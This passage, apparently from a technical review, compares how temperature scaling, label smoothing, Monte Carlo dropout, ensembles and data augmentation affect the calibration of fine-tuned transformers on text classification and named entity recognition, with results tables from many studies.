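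All the methods that helped reduced calibration error more out of domain than in domain. This does not contradict the HellaSWAG result above, because there was more error to remove out of domain. In Desai and Durrett's table, temperature scaling roughly halved BERT's error on both datasets, a reduction of 3.4 points on MNLI (out of domain) and 1.4 on SNLI (in domain).

Xiao and colleagues tested label smoothing only on BERT-base, as one of five training losses. ECE was lower in domain than out of domain with the ordinary loss, but higher with smoothing, which agrees with Desai and Durrett. Xiao and colleagues chose focal loss, which reduces the loss on examples where the true class already has a high probability, so that these examples push the logits up less. Focal loss gave a competitively low ECE in both settings.

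*UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent comparison on BERT over five seeds. Besides MNLI, it covers SST-2, where the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, and SQuAD 2.0, where the model decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question.

| Task | Plain | Temperature | Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | Ensemble of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
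| SQuAD 2.0 | 18.7 | 7.9 | 16.0 | 16.8 |
| MNLI | 8.2 | 1.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| SST-2 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Temperature scaling is again well ahead, but dropout and the ensemble tie at an average of 8.9 points, so Xiao and colleagues' ranking of the two is uncertain. Another Monte Carlo dropout setting, with five passes at a rate of 0.1, raised the error on MNLI to 9.0. These models were also weak, with an MNLI accuracy of 72%, slightly below that of Desai and Durrett's BERT trained only on SNLI, so they may have had more overconfidence to remove than a well-tuned classifier.

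UAT-LITE, proposed by Hossain and colleagues, measures how much each token's vector varies under dropout and gives unstable tokens less weight in attention. Its calibration error averaged 9.6 points alone and 3.8 when combined with temperature scaling, compared with 3.7 for temperature scaling alone. Ten passes with UAT-LITE took 22.7 times as long as one ordinary pass.

### Why averaging gains so little

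Ensembles are among the strongest calibration methods for networks trained from scratch, but their results here are weak. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the members are too alike because they all start from the same pretrained checkpoint. Averaging reduces only the variation that the members don't share. The average of five models' predictions has 20% of the variance of a single model if the predictions vary independently, but 92% if every pair has a correlation of 0.9.

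Kim, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, found support for this and added a second condition, the amount of training data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for ten epochs on three datasets, using either all the training data or a tenth of it, with five seeds. TREC sorts questions into six types, SST-2 is the sentiment task above, and 20 Newsgroups sorts long news posts into 20 topics. The table gives ECE in points.

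| Method | TREC, 10% | SST-2, 10% | 20 News, 10% | TREC, all | SST-2, all | 20 News, all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 4.08 | 7.42 | 11.37 | 2.41 | 4.13 | 9.51 |
| Label smoothing | 3.37 | 6.03 | 11.36 | 2.06 | 3.75 | 9.81 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.16 | 6.84 | 10.18 | 2.37 | 3.64 | 8.61 |
| Ensemble | 2.89 | 4.88 | 7.51 | 2.09 | 3.10 | 7.90 |
| Brier loss with entropy penalty | 2.48 | 5.68 | 6.62 | 1.35 | 3.21 | 6.75 |

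With a tenth of the data, the ensemble members disagreed often, and their average was clearly better calibrated than a single model. With all the data, the members started from the same point and overfitted the same examples, so they disagreed less and averaging helped less. The method that worked best with all the data, shown in the last row, combines the Brier loss (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label) with a penalty on very confident outputs.

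Label smoothing and Monte Carlo dropout never gained more than 1.4 points, and in some columns they had no effect or did slight harm. The tuning may have limited their gains, because Kim and colleagues chose every setting by classification performance, from smoothing values up to 0.1, dropout rates up to 0.1 and at most five passes. They did not test temperature scaling, although it had halved the calibration error of Guo and colleagues' much simpler network on 20 Newsgroups.

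The paper's own method combines the Brier loss, the penalty, the ensemble and mixup, which trains on blends of two examples and their labels. It cut ECE on 20 Newsgroups from 9.5 to 3.7 points with full data. On TREC it raised ECE from 2.4 to 2.8 points, so even a combination of methods can worsen calibration on some datasets.

Monte Carlo dropout has the same difficulty in a stronger form, because its passes share all their weights. Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, tested the version that needs the least compute, which applies dropout only in the last layer. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on six entity matching datasets, with five runs each, to classify whether two database records describe the same product, song, publication or company.

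| Dataset | Plain | Temperature | Monte Carlo dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products (Abt-Buy) | 1.93 | 1.47 | 1.93 |
| Publications, clean | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Publications, scrambled fields | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Songs, clean | 3.91 | 3.52 | 3.81 |
| Songs, scrambled fields | 4.10 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Companies | 5.52 | 4.24 | 5.43 |

Scaling reduced the error on every dataset, by up to 24%, and the reduction was statistically significant on four. Dropout made almost no significant difference. The best dropout rates averaged between 0.39 and 0.91, and validation error hardly changed until the rate was very high, as one would expect if masks in the last layer barely change the logits. Like Xiao and colleagues, Kamsteeg and colleagues attribute this to the last layer receiving identical inputs in every pass.

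These errors are not comparable with the others in this section. "Confidence" here means the probability of a match, whichever answer the model gave, and only 11% of the product pairs match, so easy non-matches dominate the average. Kamsteeg and colleagues also chose T to minimise ECE instead of NLL. On the product data, this lowered ECE but raised the root-mean-square calibration error from 5.6 to 6.3 points, because that measure gives large gaps more weight. The song data had only 109 validation pairs, and the best T for the scrambled version had a mean of 1.64 and a standard deviation of 0.91 across runs.

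*Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) describes a 2023 comparison in which a single pass without dropout was competitive with Monte Carlo dropout for text classification, and sometimes better, with much less computation. In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025), BERT with dropout came close to an ensemble's accuracy on SST-2 but was worse at detecting inputs from another source.

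### Fixed thresholds after scaling

Temperature scaling can lower ECE but break a system that already depends on a confidence threshold. Before scaling, Hossain and colleagues' BERT had confidence above 0.9 on 47% of the SQuAD questions. After scaling, it had confidence that high on none of them, and the share above 0.7 fell from 78% to 18%.

The scaled confidences better reflect the model's reliability. Before scaling, accuracy was only 70% on questions with confidence above 0.9, barely higher than the 69% on those above 0.7. The model had no group of answers that were 90% reliable, and scaling made that visible. Because this is a two-class task, scaling couldn't change how the answers ranked by confidence, and AURC stayed at 0.319.

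On MNLI, where the ranking was better, coverage at a threshold of 0.9 fell from 39% to 18%, while accuracy on the answered cases rose from 88% to 94%. Anyone who adds temperature scaling to a working system therefore has to choose the threshold again, or the system may stop answering.

### Combined models and new platforms

A combination of calibrated models isn't necessarily calibrated. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned twelve encoders, three seeds each of four pretrained models, to sort Reddit posts into anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation. Every encoder was overconfident, with temperatures between 1.32 and 1.52, and temperature scaling reduced every encoder's ECE to about 1 point or less.

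Averaging the temperature-scaled probabilities of three encoders produced underconfident predictions, because the individual temperatures had already lowered confidence and averaging lowered it again. A second temperature of 0.89, fitted to the average, cut ECE from 0.63 to 0.33 points. With all twelve encoders, the second temperature was 0.83 and ECE fell from 1.20 to 0.28 points. On an independently collected set of Reddit posts, however, the average was overconfident and needed a temperature above 1.

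Their dataset also shows how a held-out set can mislead. About 43% of the records were copies of real posts with some words deleted or replaced by synonyms, added to enlarge the small classes. In an ordinary random split, half the test records came from the same post as a training record. A classifier looks more accurate on such records than it will on new posts, so a temperature fitted to them would probably be too low. Boulila and colleagues avoided this by keeping each post and its copies in the same part of the data and testing only on original posts.

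Moving a classifier to a new platform can reduce its accuracy as well as worsen its calibration. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) reports performance losses of 27–34% on Reddit and 35–39% on Twitter, even after merging anxiety and stress, the hardest labels to tell apart. Refitting the temperature took 625 labelled posts for Reddit and 286 for Twitter. Retraining on labelled posts restored far more of the classifier's ability to separate the classes than temperature scaling did, so the paper recommends scaling only where retraining would take too many resources.

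### Newer encoders and decoders

Some recent classifiers need little correction. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), BERT models with at least six layers had an ECE of 2.7 to 3.3 points without any calibration, while a four-layer version had 16.5. In Guo and colleagues' image networks, by contrast, calibration got worse with depth. The decoder models in the PET/CT study, Gemma and Llama, gave scores near 0 or 1 about as often as the better BERT models, but their extreme scores were much less reliable.

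A high temperature may reflect the training loss rather than the model family. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a ModernBERT-based detector of machine-written text that needed T = 2.15. Its training loss rewarded only ranking machine-written texts above human ones, so nothing in training pushed its scores towards accurate probabilities. The same encoder might need a quite different T after ordinary fine-tuning.

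There is little evidence on Monte Carlo dropout in fine-tuned decoders. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) tested it on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using questions where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Calibration was worse with dropout (ECE of 11.9 points) than with the paper's own method (5.8), which learns a distribution over the small matrices added in fine-tuning. Both got about half the answers right. The result doesn't show how either method compares with temperature scaling.

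### Failures by task, shift and tool

The table lists cases in which a method improved calibration only slightly or made it worse. ECE is in percentage points. Xiao and colleagues plot their results, so the table gives only the direction of the change for their work.

| Tool | Task and model | Shift | Without | With | Study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | Commonsense reasoning, BERT | SWAG to HellaSWAG | 12.6 | 12.8 | Desai and Durrett |
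| Temperature scaling | Paraphrase detection, BERT | Quora to Twitter | 8.5 | 7.2 | Desai and Durrett |
| Temperature scaling, smoothed model | Language inference, RoBERTa | None | 6.4 | 8.7 | Desai and Durrett |
| Label smoothing | Commonsense reasoning, BERT | None | 2.5 | 10.0 | Desai and Durrett |
| Label smoothing | Language inference, RoBERTa | SNLI to MNLI | 3.6 | 4.5 | Desai and Durrett |
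| Label smoothing | 20 news topics, RoBERTa | None | 9.5 | 9.8 | Kim and colleagues |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Commonsense reasoning, several models | SWAG to HellaSWAG | – | Higher | Xiao and colleagues |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 5 passes | Language inference, BERT | None | 8.2 | 9.0 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Question types, RoBERTa, 10% of data | None | 4.1 | 4.2 | Kim and colleagues |
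| Monte Carlo dropout, last layer | Product matching, RoBERTa | None | 1.9 | 1.9 | Kamsteeg and colleagues |

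## Results in named entity recognition

There is less evidence on named entity recognition than on text classification, and the two most direct comparisons have conflicting results. Hashimoto and colleagues ran both in 2024, fine-tuning the same transformer on the same broadcast news from OntoNotes. In their data augmentation study, none of the three methods lowered ECE by more than 0.25 points, but in their nearest-neighbour study all three lowered it, with temperature scaling reducing it by almost a third.

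### Six genres in the augmentation study

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training sentences. Researchers had used it to raise F1 when labelled data is scarce, and Hashimoto and colleagues tested whether it also calibrates a tagger, since it does not slow prediction. They compared four methods. Token replacement swaps a word for another with the same label, name replacement swaps a whole name for another of the same type, and synonym replacement swaps a word for a synonym from the dictionary WordNet. Masked-entity modelling hides the names in a sentence and has a language model fill in new ones.

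The tagger was mDeBERTaV3-base, a multilingual encoder with 278 million parameters, trained ten times on each genre. Temperature scaling fitted T to the loss on development data, label smoothing was tried with five values of ε between 0.01 and 0.3, and Monte Carlo dropout averaged 20 passes. Confidence in a name was the product of its tokens' probabilities. The table gives ECE in points for models tested on the genre they were trained on.

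| Method | Broadcast news | Newswire | Magazines | Broadcast conversation | Web | Telephone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 11.50 | 11.74 | 15.75 | 18.87 | 28.86 | 31.17 |
| Temperature scaling | 11.25 | 11.71 | 15.40 | 18.86 | 29.70 | 27.95 |
| Label smoothing | 11.42 | 12.05 | 15.59 | 19.29 | 29.34 | 26.46 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 11.38 | 11.83 | 15.89 | 18.69 | 28.41 | 29.01 |
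| Token replacement | 11.72 | 11.82 | 15.12 | 19.15 | 28.72 | 28.78 |
| Name replacement | 11.59 | 11.50 | 14.66 | 19.13 | 27.08 | 28.65 |
| Synonym replacement | 11.38 | 11.71 | 15.29 | 18.16 | 29.72 | 27.30 |
| Masked-entity modelling | 10.75 | 11.28 | 13.94 | 18.59 | 26.58 | 25.71 |

Outside the telephone genre, the three standard methods had almost no effect. The largest reduction was 0.45 points, from dropout on web text, and the largest increase was 0.84, from temperature scaling on the same genre. The plain broadcast-news model had a standard deviation of 0.75 across runs, so the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 0.3, and the gain of 0.25 from temperature scaling could easily be chance.

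Masked-entity modelling had the lowest calibration error in five of the six genres. In four of them it was significantly better than the standard tools, but the gain over the plain model was only 0.5 to 2.3 points. An error of 10.75 is far above the 1 or 2 points that temperature scaling often reaches on whole texts.

Telephone conversations are the exception. Smoothing cut ECE there by 4.7 points, temperature scaling by 3.2 and dropout by 2.2, but smoothing also lowered F1 from 69.5 to 66.0. Masked-entity modelling had the lowest ECE, a reduction of 5.46 points, but lowered F1 by six points to 63.5. The text of the paper gives the best ECE reduction for telephone-trained models as 6.01 points, but that figure matches their result on broadcast news, where the same augmentation lowered F1 by 9.5 points.

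Temperature scaling can't change a tagger's answers, yet the telephone model's F1 was 69.5 without it and 67.5 with it. The two rows must come from separately trained models, so some of the 3.2 points credited to temperature scaling may come from differences between the two sets of runs.

Hashimoto and colleagues also measured how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve. On broadcast news, all eight methods scored between 97.2 and 97.4 out of 100, so none of them changed the ranking much. The scores are high partly because most answers were right, which also raises this measure.

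### Other genres and languages

They then tested the models from four of the genres on the other five. For models trained on broadcast news, newswire or broadcast conversation, no standard tool changed ECE by more than 1.1 points on any new genre. Web text was by far the hardest target, where these models had an ECE of 57 to 60 points before any treatment and an F1 of about 46.

Label smoothing again lowered the telephone-trained models' error on four new genres, by 2.0 to 4.1 points, but raised it by 2.1 points on web text. The next table averages ECE over all six test genres, including the training genre.

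| Method | Trained on broadcast conversation | Trained on broadcast news | Trained on newswire | Trained on telephone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 27.07 | 26.08 | 26.66 | 37.66 |
| Temperature scaling | 27.25 | 26.17 | 26.68 | 36.66 |
| Label smoothing | 27.19 | 25.88 | 26.52 | 35.24 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 27.15 | 25.90 | 26.62 | 36.80 |
| Token replacement | 27.65 | 26.49 | 27.28 | 35.90 |
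| Name replacement | 27.33 | 26.21 | 26.26 | 36.38 |
| Synonym replacement | 27.23 | 26.11 | 27.47 | 35.24 |
| Masked-entity modelling | 27.95 | 26.63 | 27.62 | 34.83 |

Augmentation is no longer ahead in these averages. With either broadcast genre as training data, all four kinds of augmentation were slightly worse than no treatment, and with newswire only name replacement was better. Masked-entity modelling, the best method within a genre, had the highest average error for three of the four training genres. Web text has a large effect on these averages, since it accounts for more than a third of the total error for the plain broadcast-news model.

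Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that swapping words or names produces sentences too similar to the originals. In their plots of the model's internal vectors, the augmented names lay close to the training data, while parts of the web test set lay in regions that neither covered. Adding new names to the training data seems not to matter. Masked-entity modelling added 35% to 46% more distinct names, but hardly any of them appeared in the test sets, and name replacement improved calibration in several genres without adding any new names.

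The cross-lingual test used MultiCoNER, a set of Wikipedia sentences, questions and search queries labelled with six entity types. Training used 15,300 English examples, and testing used 10,000 examples in each language.

| Method | English | German | Spanish | Hindi | Bangla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 28.29 | 31.31 | 31.22 | 46.84 | 49.60 |
| Temperature scaling | 28.46 | 31.45 | 31.24 | 46.83 | 48.85 |
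| Label smoothing | 28.50 | 31.50 | 31.43 | 46.36 | 48.00 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 28.57 | 31.64 | 31.47 | 47.42 | 49.29 |
| Name replacement | 28.01 | 31.12 | 30.75 | 46.96 | 49.54 |
| Synonym replacement | 28.15 | 31.17 | 31.60 | 45.85 | 47.67 |
| Masked-entity modelling | 28.53 | 32.61 | 32.09 | 47.91 | 50.77 |

In English, German and Spanish, every standard tool slightly increased the error. Masked-entity modelling was worse than no treatment in all five languages, so its success on OntoNotes didn't carry over to another dataset. Error was generally higher for languages with less text in mDeBERTaV3's pretraining data, which had the most text in English, followed by German, Spanish, Hindi and Bangla. However, the errors for German and Spanish were almost equal.

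Adding more augmented data strengthened each method's effect, whether good or bad. Masked-entity modelling improved further on telephone data and deteriorated further on MultiCoNER. Hashimoto and colleagues argue that augmentation calibrates better when the new sentences have low perplexity, meaning that a language model gives their words high probability. Name replacement had the lowest perplexity in every dataset but wasn't the best method in any OntoNotes genre, so perplexity explains only part of the pattern.

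### The nearest-neighbour study

In the nearest-neighbour study, Hashimoto and colleagues tested a new method that adjusts confidence according to the most similar training examples. They also ran temperature scaling, label smoothing and Monte Carlo dropout on both whole texts and names in the same experiments. The tasks were film-review sentiment (IMDb), language inference (MNLI) and recognising names in broadcast news. They used mDeBERTaV3-base for reviews and names and the English DeBERTaV3-base for inference, with five runs each. The test sets from other sources were Yelp restaurant reviews, SNLI, and the newswire and telephone genres of OntoNotes. The table gives ECE in points.

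| Test data | Plain | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Monte Carlo dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDb | 4.42 | 4.10 | 1.88 | 4.28 |
| Yelp (outside) | 4.69 | 5.10 | 2.53 | 4.33 |
| MNLI | 8.36 | 2.73 | 2.89 | 8.13 |
| SNLI (outside) | 9.77 | 3.92 | 3.97 | 9.62 |
| Names, broadcast news | 7.79 | 5.34 | 6.46 | 6.76 |
| Names, newswire (outside) | 17.05 | 12.76 | 14.78 | 15.27 |
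| Names, telephone (outside) | 21.20 | 19.69 | 20.99 | 21.93 |

On broadcast-news names, temperature scaling cut ECE by 31%, label smoothing by 17% and dropout by 13%. On MNLI, scaling and smoothing each cut it by about two thirds, as one would expect if these methods suit whole texts better than names. IMDb and Yelp fit that explanation less well, because temperature scaling cut ECE by only 7% on IMDb and slightly increased it on Yelp. Dropout did better on names than on either text task, where it cut ECE by only 3%.

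Temperature scaling was the best of the three methods on names in all three genres. It reduced calibration error by 4.3 points on newswire, more than on broadcast news, but left an error of 12.8 points. On telephone conversations it removed only 1.5 of 21.2 points, and dropout increased the error.

The ranking results are less favourable to smoothing. The table gives E-AURC multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better.

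| Test data | Plain | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Monte Carlo dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDb | 10.60 | 11.36 | 14.52 | 9.17 |
| Yelp (outside) | 11.84 | 12.91 | 12.90 | 10.01 |
| MNLI | 31.29 | 31.24 | 37.98 | 32.31 |
| SNLI (outside) | 37.62 | 38.40 | 44.18 | 37.19 |
| Names, broadcast news | 21.90 | 19.63 | 24.93 | 19.91 |
| Names, newswire (outside) | 81.49 | 72.90 | 81.50 | 77.21 |
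| Names, telephone (outside) | 76.05 | 71.87 | 76.65 | 75.68 |

Smoothing never improved the ranking and worsened it on most test sets. The text results varied too much between runs to prove much, with a standard deviation of 12.6 for the smoothed MNLI models. The runs on broadcast-news names were much more consistent, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.3, so the rise from 21.9 to 24.9 is probably real. This suggests that smoothing harms selective prediction for names, and it provides some of the missing evidence on that effect in fine-tuned transformers. Hashimoto and colleagues chose ε by F1 on validation data, which does not protect the ranking.

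Temperature scaling improved the ranking of names by confidence in all three genres. This is possible because a tagger has 37 labels and many names have several tokens, so a new temperature can change which of two names has the higher confidence. But some of the improvement may come from differences between training runs. With two classes, scaling can't change the ranking, yet E-AURC on IMDb rose from 10.60 to 11.36. The scaled and unscaled rows apparently come from separately trained models, as in the augmentation study.

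The study also tested several newer methods on named entity recognition. Density Softmax, which lowers confidence on inputs unlike the training data, had an ECE of 7.32 on broadcast news. E-NER, a training method designed for entity recognition, had an ECE of 7.98, slightly worse than the uncalibrated model, though its E-AURC of 19.4 matched that of temperature scaling. Density Aware Calibration gives each input its own temperature, based on how far its vectors at each layer lie from those of the training data. It cut ECE to 1.62 without clearly improving the ranking of predictions by confidence.

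Inference times favour the tools that need a single pass. The table gives seconds per test set.

| Test set | Plain | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Monte Carlo dropout | Density Aware Calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 8.41 | 8.42 | 8.44 | 157.52 | 785.15 |
| Names, broadcast news | 2.49 | 2.51 | 2.53 | 39.81 | 183.46 |

Twenty dropout passes took 16 to 19 times as long as one ordinary pass. In the augmentation study, they took 272 seconds on the English MultiCoNER test set, compared with 15 seconds for the plain model. Density Aware Calibration took 74 times as long as the plain model on named entity recognition.

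### Why the two studies might disagree

On broadcast news, temperature scaling gained 2.45 points in one study and 0.25 in the other, where the standard error was about 0.3. This difference is too large to be noise. Both studies used the same base model, 10,683 training sentences, a batch size of 32, a learning rate of 0.00001 and the same limit on gradient size.

The untreated models had an ECE of 11.50 on broadcast news in the augmentation study and 7.79 in the nearest-neighbour study. On newswire, the same kind of model had an ECE of 20.05 and 17.05 respectively, and on telephone conversations 25.42 and 21.20. ECE was 3 to 4 points higher in the augmentation study in all three domains, which suggests a systematic difference in training or scoring.

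Training is one possible explanation. For the augmentation study, Hashimoto and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate that changed linearly, and they stopped training after five checks without improvement. The training settings reported in the nearest-neighbour paper include neither an optimiser nor a stopping rule. If its models trained for longer, they would have been more overconfident, leaving more for temperature scaling to correct. But then their plain versions should have been worse calibrated than those in the augmentation study, and they were better calibrated. The fitted temperatures would help here, because values near 1 in the augmentation study would mean that its token probabilities needed no correction.

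The search for T is a less likely cause. One study used Optuna, a general tuning library, to try 100 values between 0.001 and 5, and the nearest-neighbour study used L-BFGS. Either method should come close to the best value for a single parameter, unless L-BFGS stopped before converging. That would have hidden a gain in the nearest-neighbour study rather than created one.

The other possible explanation is that the studies scored calibration differently, and there are signs that they did. In the nearest-neighbour study, which used ten bins, MCE on broadcast news averaged 50 points and varied widely between runs. In the augmentation study, it was 16.1 points with a standard deviation of 2.0. The smaller variation suggests that the augmentation study used fewer bins or a different kind of bin, but its definition of ECE doesn't specify the number.

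Different bins could not explain the gap in ECE, though, because if a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy however the bins are drawn. The studies may instead have scored different sets of names. The augmentation study's plain model had an F1 of 90.25 on broadcast news. If its precision and recall were equal, 9.75% of its predicted names would be wrong, and an overconfident model's ECE can't exceed its error rate. An ECE of 11.50 therefore means that either precision was below 88.5% and recall above 92%, or ECE was calculated on something other than the predicted names used for F1.

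The nearest-neighbour paper also describes its scoring inconsistently. Its evaluation section describes pooling the labels and confidences of all tokens, but its results section describes multiplying token probabilities to get one confidence per name. The second description fits the numbers better. A tagger that finds names this well probably mislabels only about 2% of tokens, since most tokens are easy O tokens, and an overconfident model with so few errors could not have a token-level ECE of 7.79. The released code would show which method was used. One study found a modest benefit from temperature scaling and the other found none, and if both scored whole names, neither is clearly the better guide.

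### German names, scored by token

An earlier study with a different design supports temperature scaling more strongly. In *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction*, Reich, Mueller and Andrews (2020) fine-tuned the last four layers of a multilingual BERT on the German part of CoNLL-2003. They mainly studied distilling an ensemble into a single model, but they also tested temperature scaling and label smoothing.

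They measured calibration on tokens. For each entity type, they took the 2N predictions most confident in that type, where N is the number of tokens that truly belong to it. They computed ECE over those predictions, then took a weighted sum across types. This balanced ECE leaves out most of the easy O tokens, which would otherwise hide calibration errors. Because it doesn't multiply probabilities across a name, its values can't be compared directly with those above.

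| Model | Balanced ECE | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single model | 8.54 | 81.7 |
| Single model, temperature scaling | 4.10 | 81.7 |
| Single model, label smoothing (ε = 0.1) | 5.31 | 80.5 |
| Average of nine models | 4.34 | 83.5 |
| Average of nine models, temperature scaling | 3.43 | 83.3 |

Temperature scaling halved the calibration error, and label smoothing cut it by 38% but lowered F1 by about 1 point. Reich and colleagues' Brier scores support their claim that scaling a single model does not surpass an ensemble's calibration, but on balanced ECE the scaled single model did slightly better than the unscaled ensemble (4.10 against 4.34). The ensemble was also better at finding names, which temperature scaling cannot improve.

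These results weaken one explanation for the null result in the augmentation study, that early stopping alone made temperature scaling redundant. Reich and colleagues also stopped most of their training runs early, and temperature scaling still improved their models' calibration considerably.

Label smoothing worsened the calibration of ensembles. Averaging nine smoothed models gave a balanced ECE of 5.05, compared with 4.34 for nine unsmoothed ones. The effect was much clearer in translation models. Averaging seven smoothed English-to-German models nearly doubled next-token ECE, from 3.5 to 6.8 points, while averaging seven unsmoothed ones cut it from 3.7 to 1.0. The smoothed models were already underconfident, and averaging made them more so.

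### Finding errors with dropout

Monte Carlo dropout may help to find a model's mistakes as well as to calibrate it. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested this with ELECTRA, an encoder with 110 million parameters, on English CoNLL-2003 and three text classification datasets: SST-2, MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). They trained on a tenth of SST-2 and CoNLL-2003, and ran each experiment six times.

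They scored entity recognition at token level and at sentence level. At token level, each token is a separate case. At sentence level, a sentence counts as wrong if any of its labels is wrong, and its uncertainty is the sum of its tokens' uncertainties. The table gives the area under their risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, on a different scale from E-AURC. For dropout and the ensemble, the uncertainty score is 1 minus the mean probability of the chosen class.

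| Task | Plain softmax | Monte Carlo dropout, 20 passes | Ensemble of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 22.32 | 14.38 | 13.01 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 17.93 | 14.00 | 12.13 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 49.48 | 42.95 | 43.73 |
| Names, by sentence | 18.81 | 15.79 | 13.93 |
| Names, by token | 6.08 | 6.04 | 4.16 |

Dropout improved error detection by 13% to 36% on whole texts and by 16% on sentences containing names, but not on single tokens. Kim and colleagues found that averaging helps most when training data is scarce, so a tenth of CoNLL-2003 should have been a favourable setting. The ensemble did improve on the softmax at token level, but dropout with twenty random masks of one model did not.

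With dropout scores and a training penalty on confident mistakes, overall accuracy on paraphrases rises from 88.4% to 96.0% if people relabel the 20% of pairs that the model is least certain about. With the plain softmax, accuracy after relabeling would be 1.3 points lower.

Other methods also lost their advantage in named entity recognition. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's vector lies from the nearest cluster of training examples, beat the plain softmax on all three classification tasks, but at token level it scored 10.33 against the softmax's 6.08 (lower is better). The penalty on confident mistakes cut the score on paraphrases from 22.3 to 14.6 without any dropout, but raised it on names from 6.1 to 6.8 at token level and from 18.8 to 21.3 at sentence level. Vazhentsev and colleagues did not test label smoothing, or temperature scaling on its own.

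Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, tested uncertainty scores outside the training domain. For entity recognition, they trained on 4,382 Danish news sentences and used 109 Danish tweets as the out-of-domain test. They compared eight kinds of model, including a Danish BERT with Monte Carlo dropout. They measured how well uncertainty tracks error using Kendall's τ between the tokens' uncertainty and their loss, where 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated.

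For BERT with dropout, τ fell from 0.42 on news to 0.17 on tweets. For a version of BERT that estimates uncertainty from the density of the training data, it fell from 0.56 to 0.25. For an LSTM, an older recurrent network, trained from scratch, it fell only from 0.50 to 0.47. The fine-tuned transformers' uncertainty was thus a poor guide to their mistakes on tweets, where a user would most need it. More training data made this worse. On tweets, the density-based BERT's uncertainty tracked its loss best when the model had trained on the fewest sentences.

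Ulmer and colleagues included no plain fine-tuned BERT as a baseline, so the effect of dropout can't be determined from their results. Their ECE figures are also of little use for comparing models. A model that labelled 22% of the Danish tokens correctly had an ECE of 17.2, and the dropout model, which labelled 94% correctly, had 16.4. The dropout model's accuracy overstates its performance because most tokens are O. Its macro F1, which gives every label equal weight, was only 0.29.

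*Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) describes a tagger trained to find biomarkers in medical notes. In a note about breast cancer, it correctly marked "ER", for estrogen receptor. In a note about a patient admitted with chest pain, it marked "ER" again with a probability of 0.999, though the letters meant emergency room. A threshold strict enough to reject that answer would also reject many correct ones, and a single temperature would lower the confidence of correct and incorrect answers alike. The paper uses a separate filter trained to recognise weak predictions, so its results don't measure how well temperature scaling, label smoothing or Monte Carlo dropout would have worked on the same notes.

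## Why the gains shrink on entities

Several things might explain why temperature scaling, label smoothing and Monte Carlo dropout improve calibration less for names than for whole texts. Most tokens carry the O label, a name often has several tokens, neighbouring labels depend on each other, and rare names have little training data. Differences between experiments may also explain part of the gap. None of the studies below varied one of these factors alone, so the evidence for each is indirect. Anyone with labelled held-out data can check for most of them.

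### O tokens dominate

Suppose a tagger labels 1,000 tokens. It labels 900 of them O with a confidence of 0.99 and is right 99.8% of the time. It gives the other 100 an entity label with a confidence of 0.95 and is right 85% of the time. All 1,000 predictions fall in the top bin of ten, where the mean confidence is 98.60% and the accuracy is 98.32%. ECE is therefore only 0.28 points, even though the tagger is overconfident by 10 points on the tokens it labels as entities.

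Temperature scaling doesn't help because it divides every logit margin by the same number, while the O tokens need larger margins and the entity tokens need smaller ones. If each prediction is a choice between two labels, the margins are ln 99 = 4.60 for the O tokens and ln 19 = 2.94 for the entity tokens. The margins that match the accuracies are 6.21 and 1.73.

| Tokens | Confidence | Accuracy | T the group needs | Confidence after a joint fit |
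| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 labelled O | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.74 | 0.991 |
| 100 with an entity label | 0.950 | 0.850 | 1.70 | 0.952 |

The joint fit gives T = 0.98. At the start of the fit, each token's influence on T is its margin times the gap between accuracy and confidence. The O tokens contribute 900 × 4.60 × 0.008 = 33 towards a lower T, and the entity tokens contribute 100 × 2.94 × 0.10 = 29 towards a higher one, so the two almost cancel. Even if the O tokens were perfectly calibrated, with an accuracy of 99%, T would be 1.11 and the entity tokens would still be 8 points too confident.

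O tokens cause problems both in measuring calibration error and in fitting T. Reich and colleagues use a balanced ECE because of the measurement problem, which is even worse for models that score whole spans. Only 0.93% of the candidate spans in CoNLL-2003 are entities, so a model that gave every span a probability of zero would have an ECE of only 0.93 percentage points.

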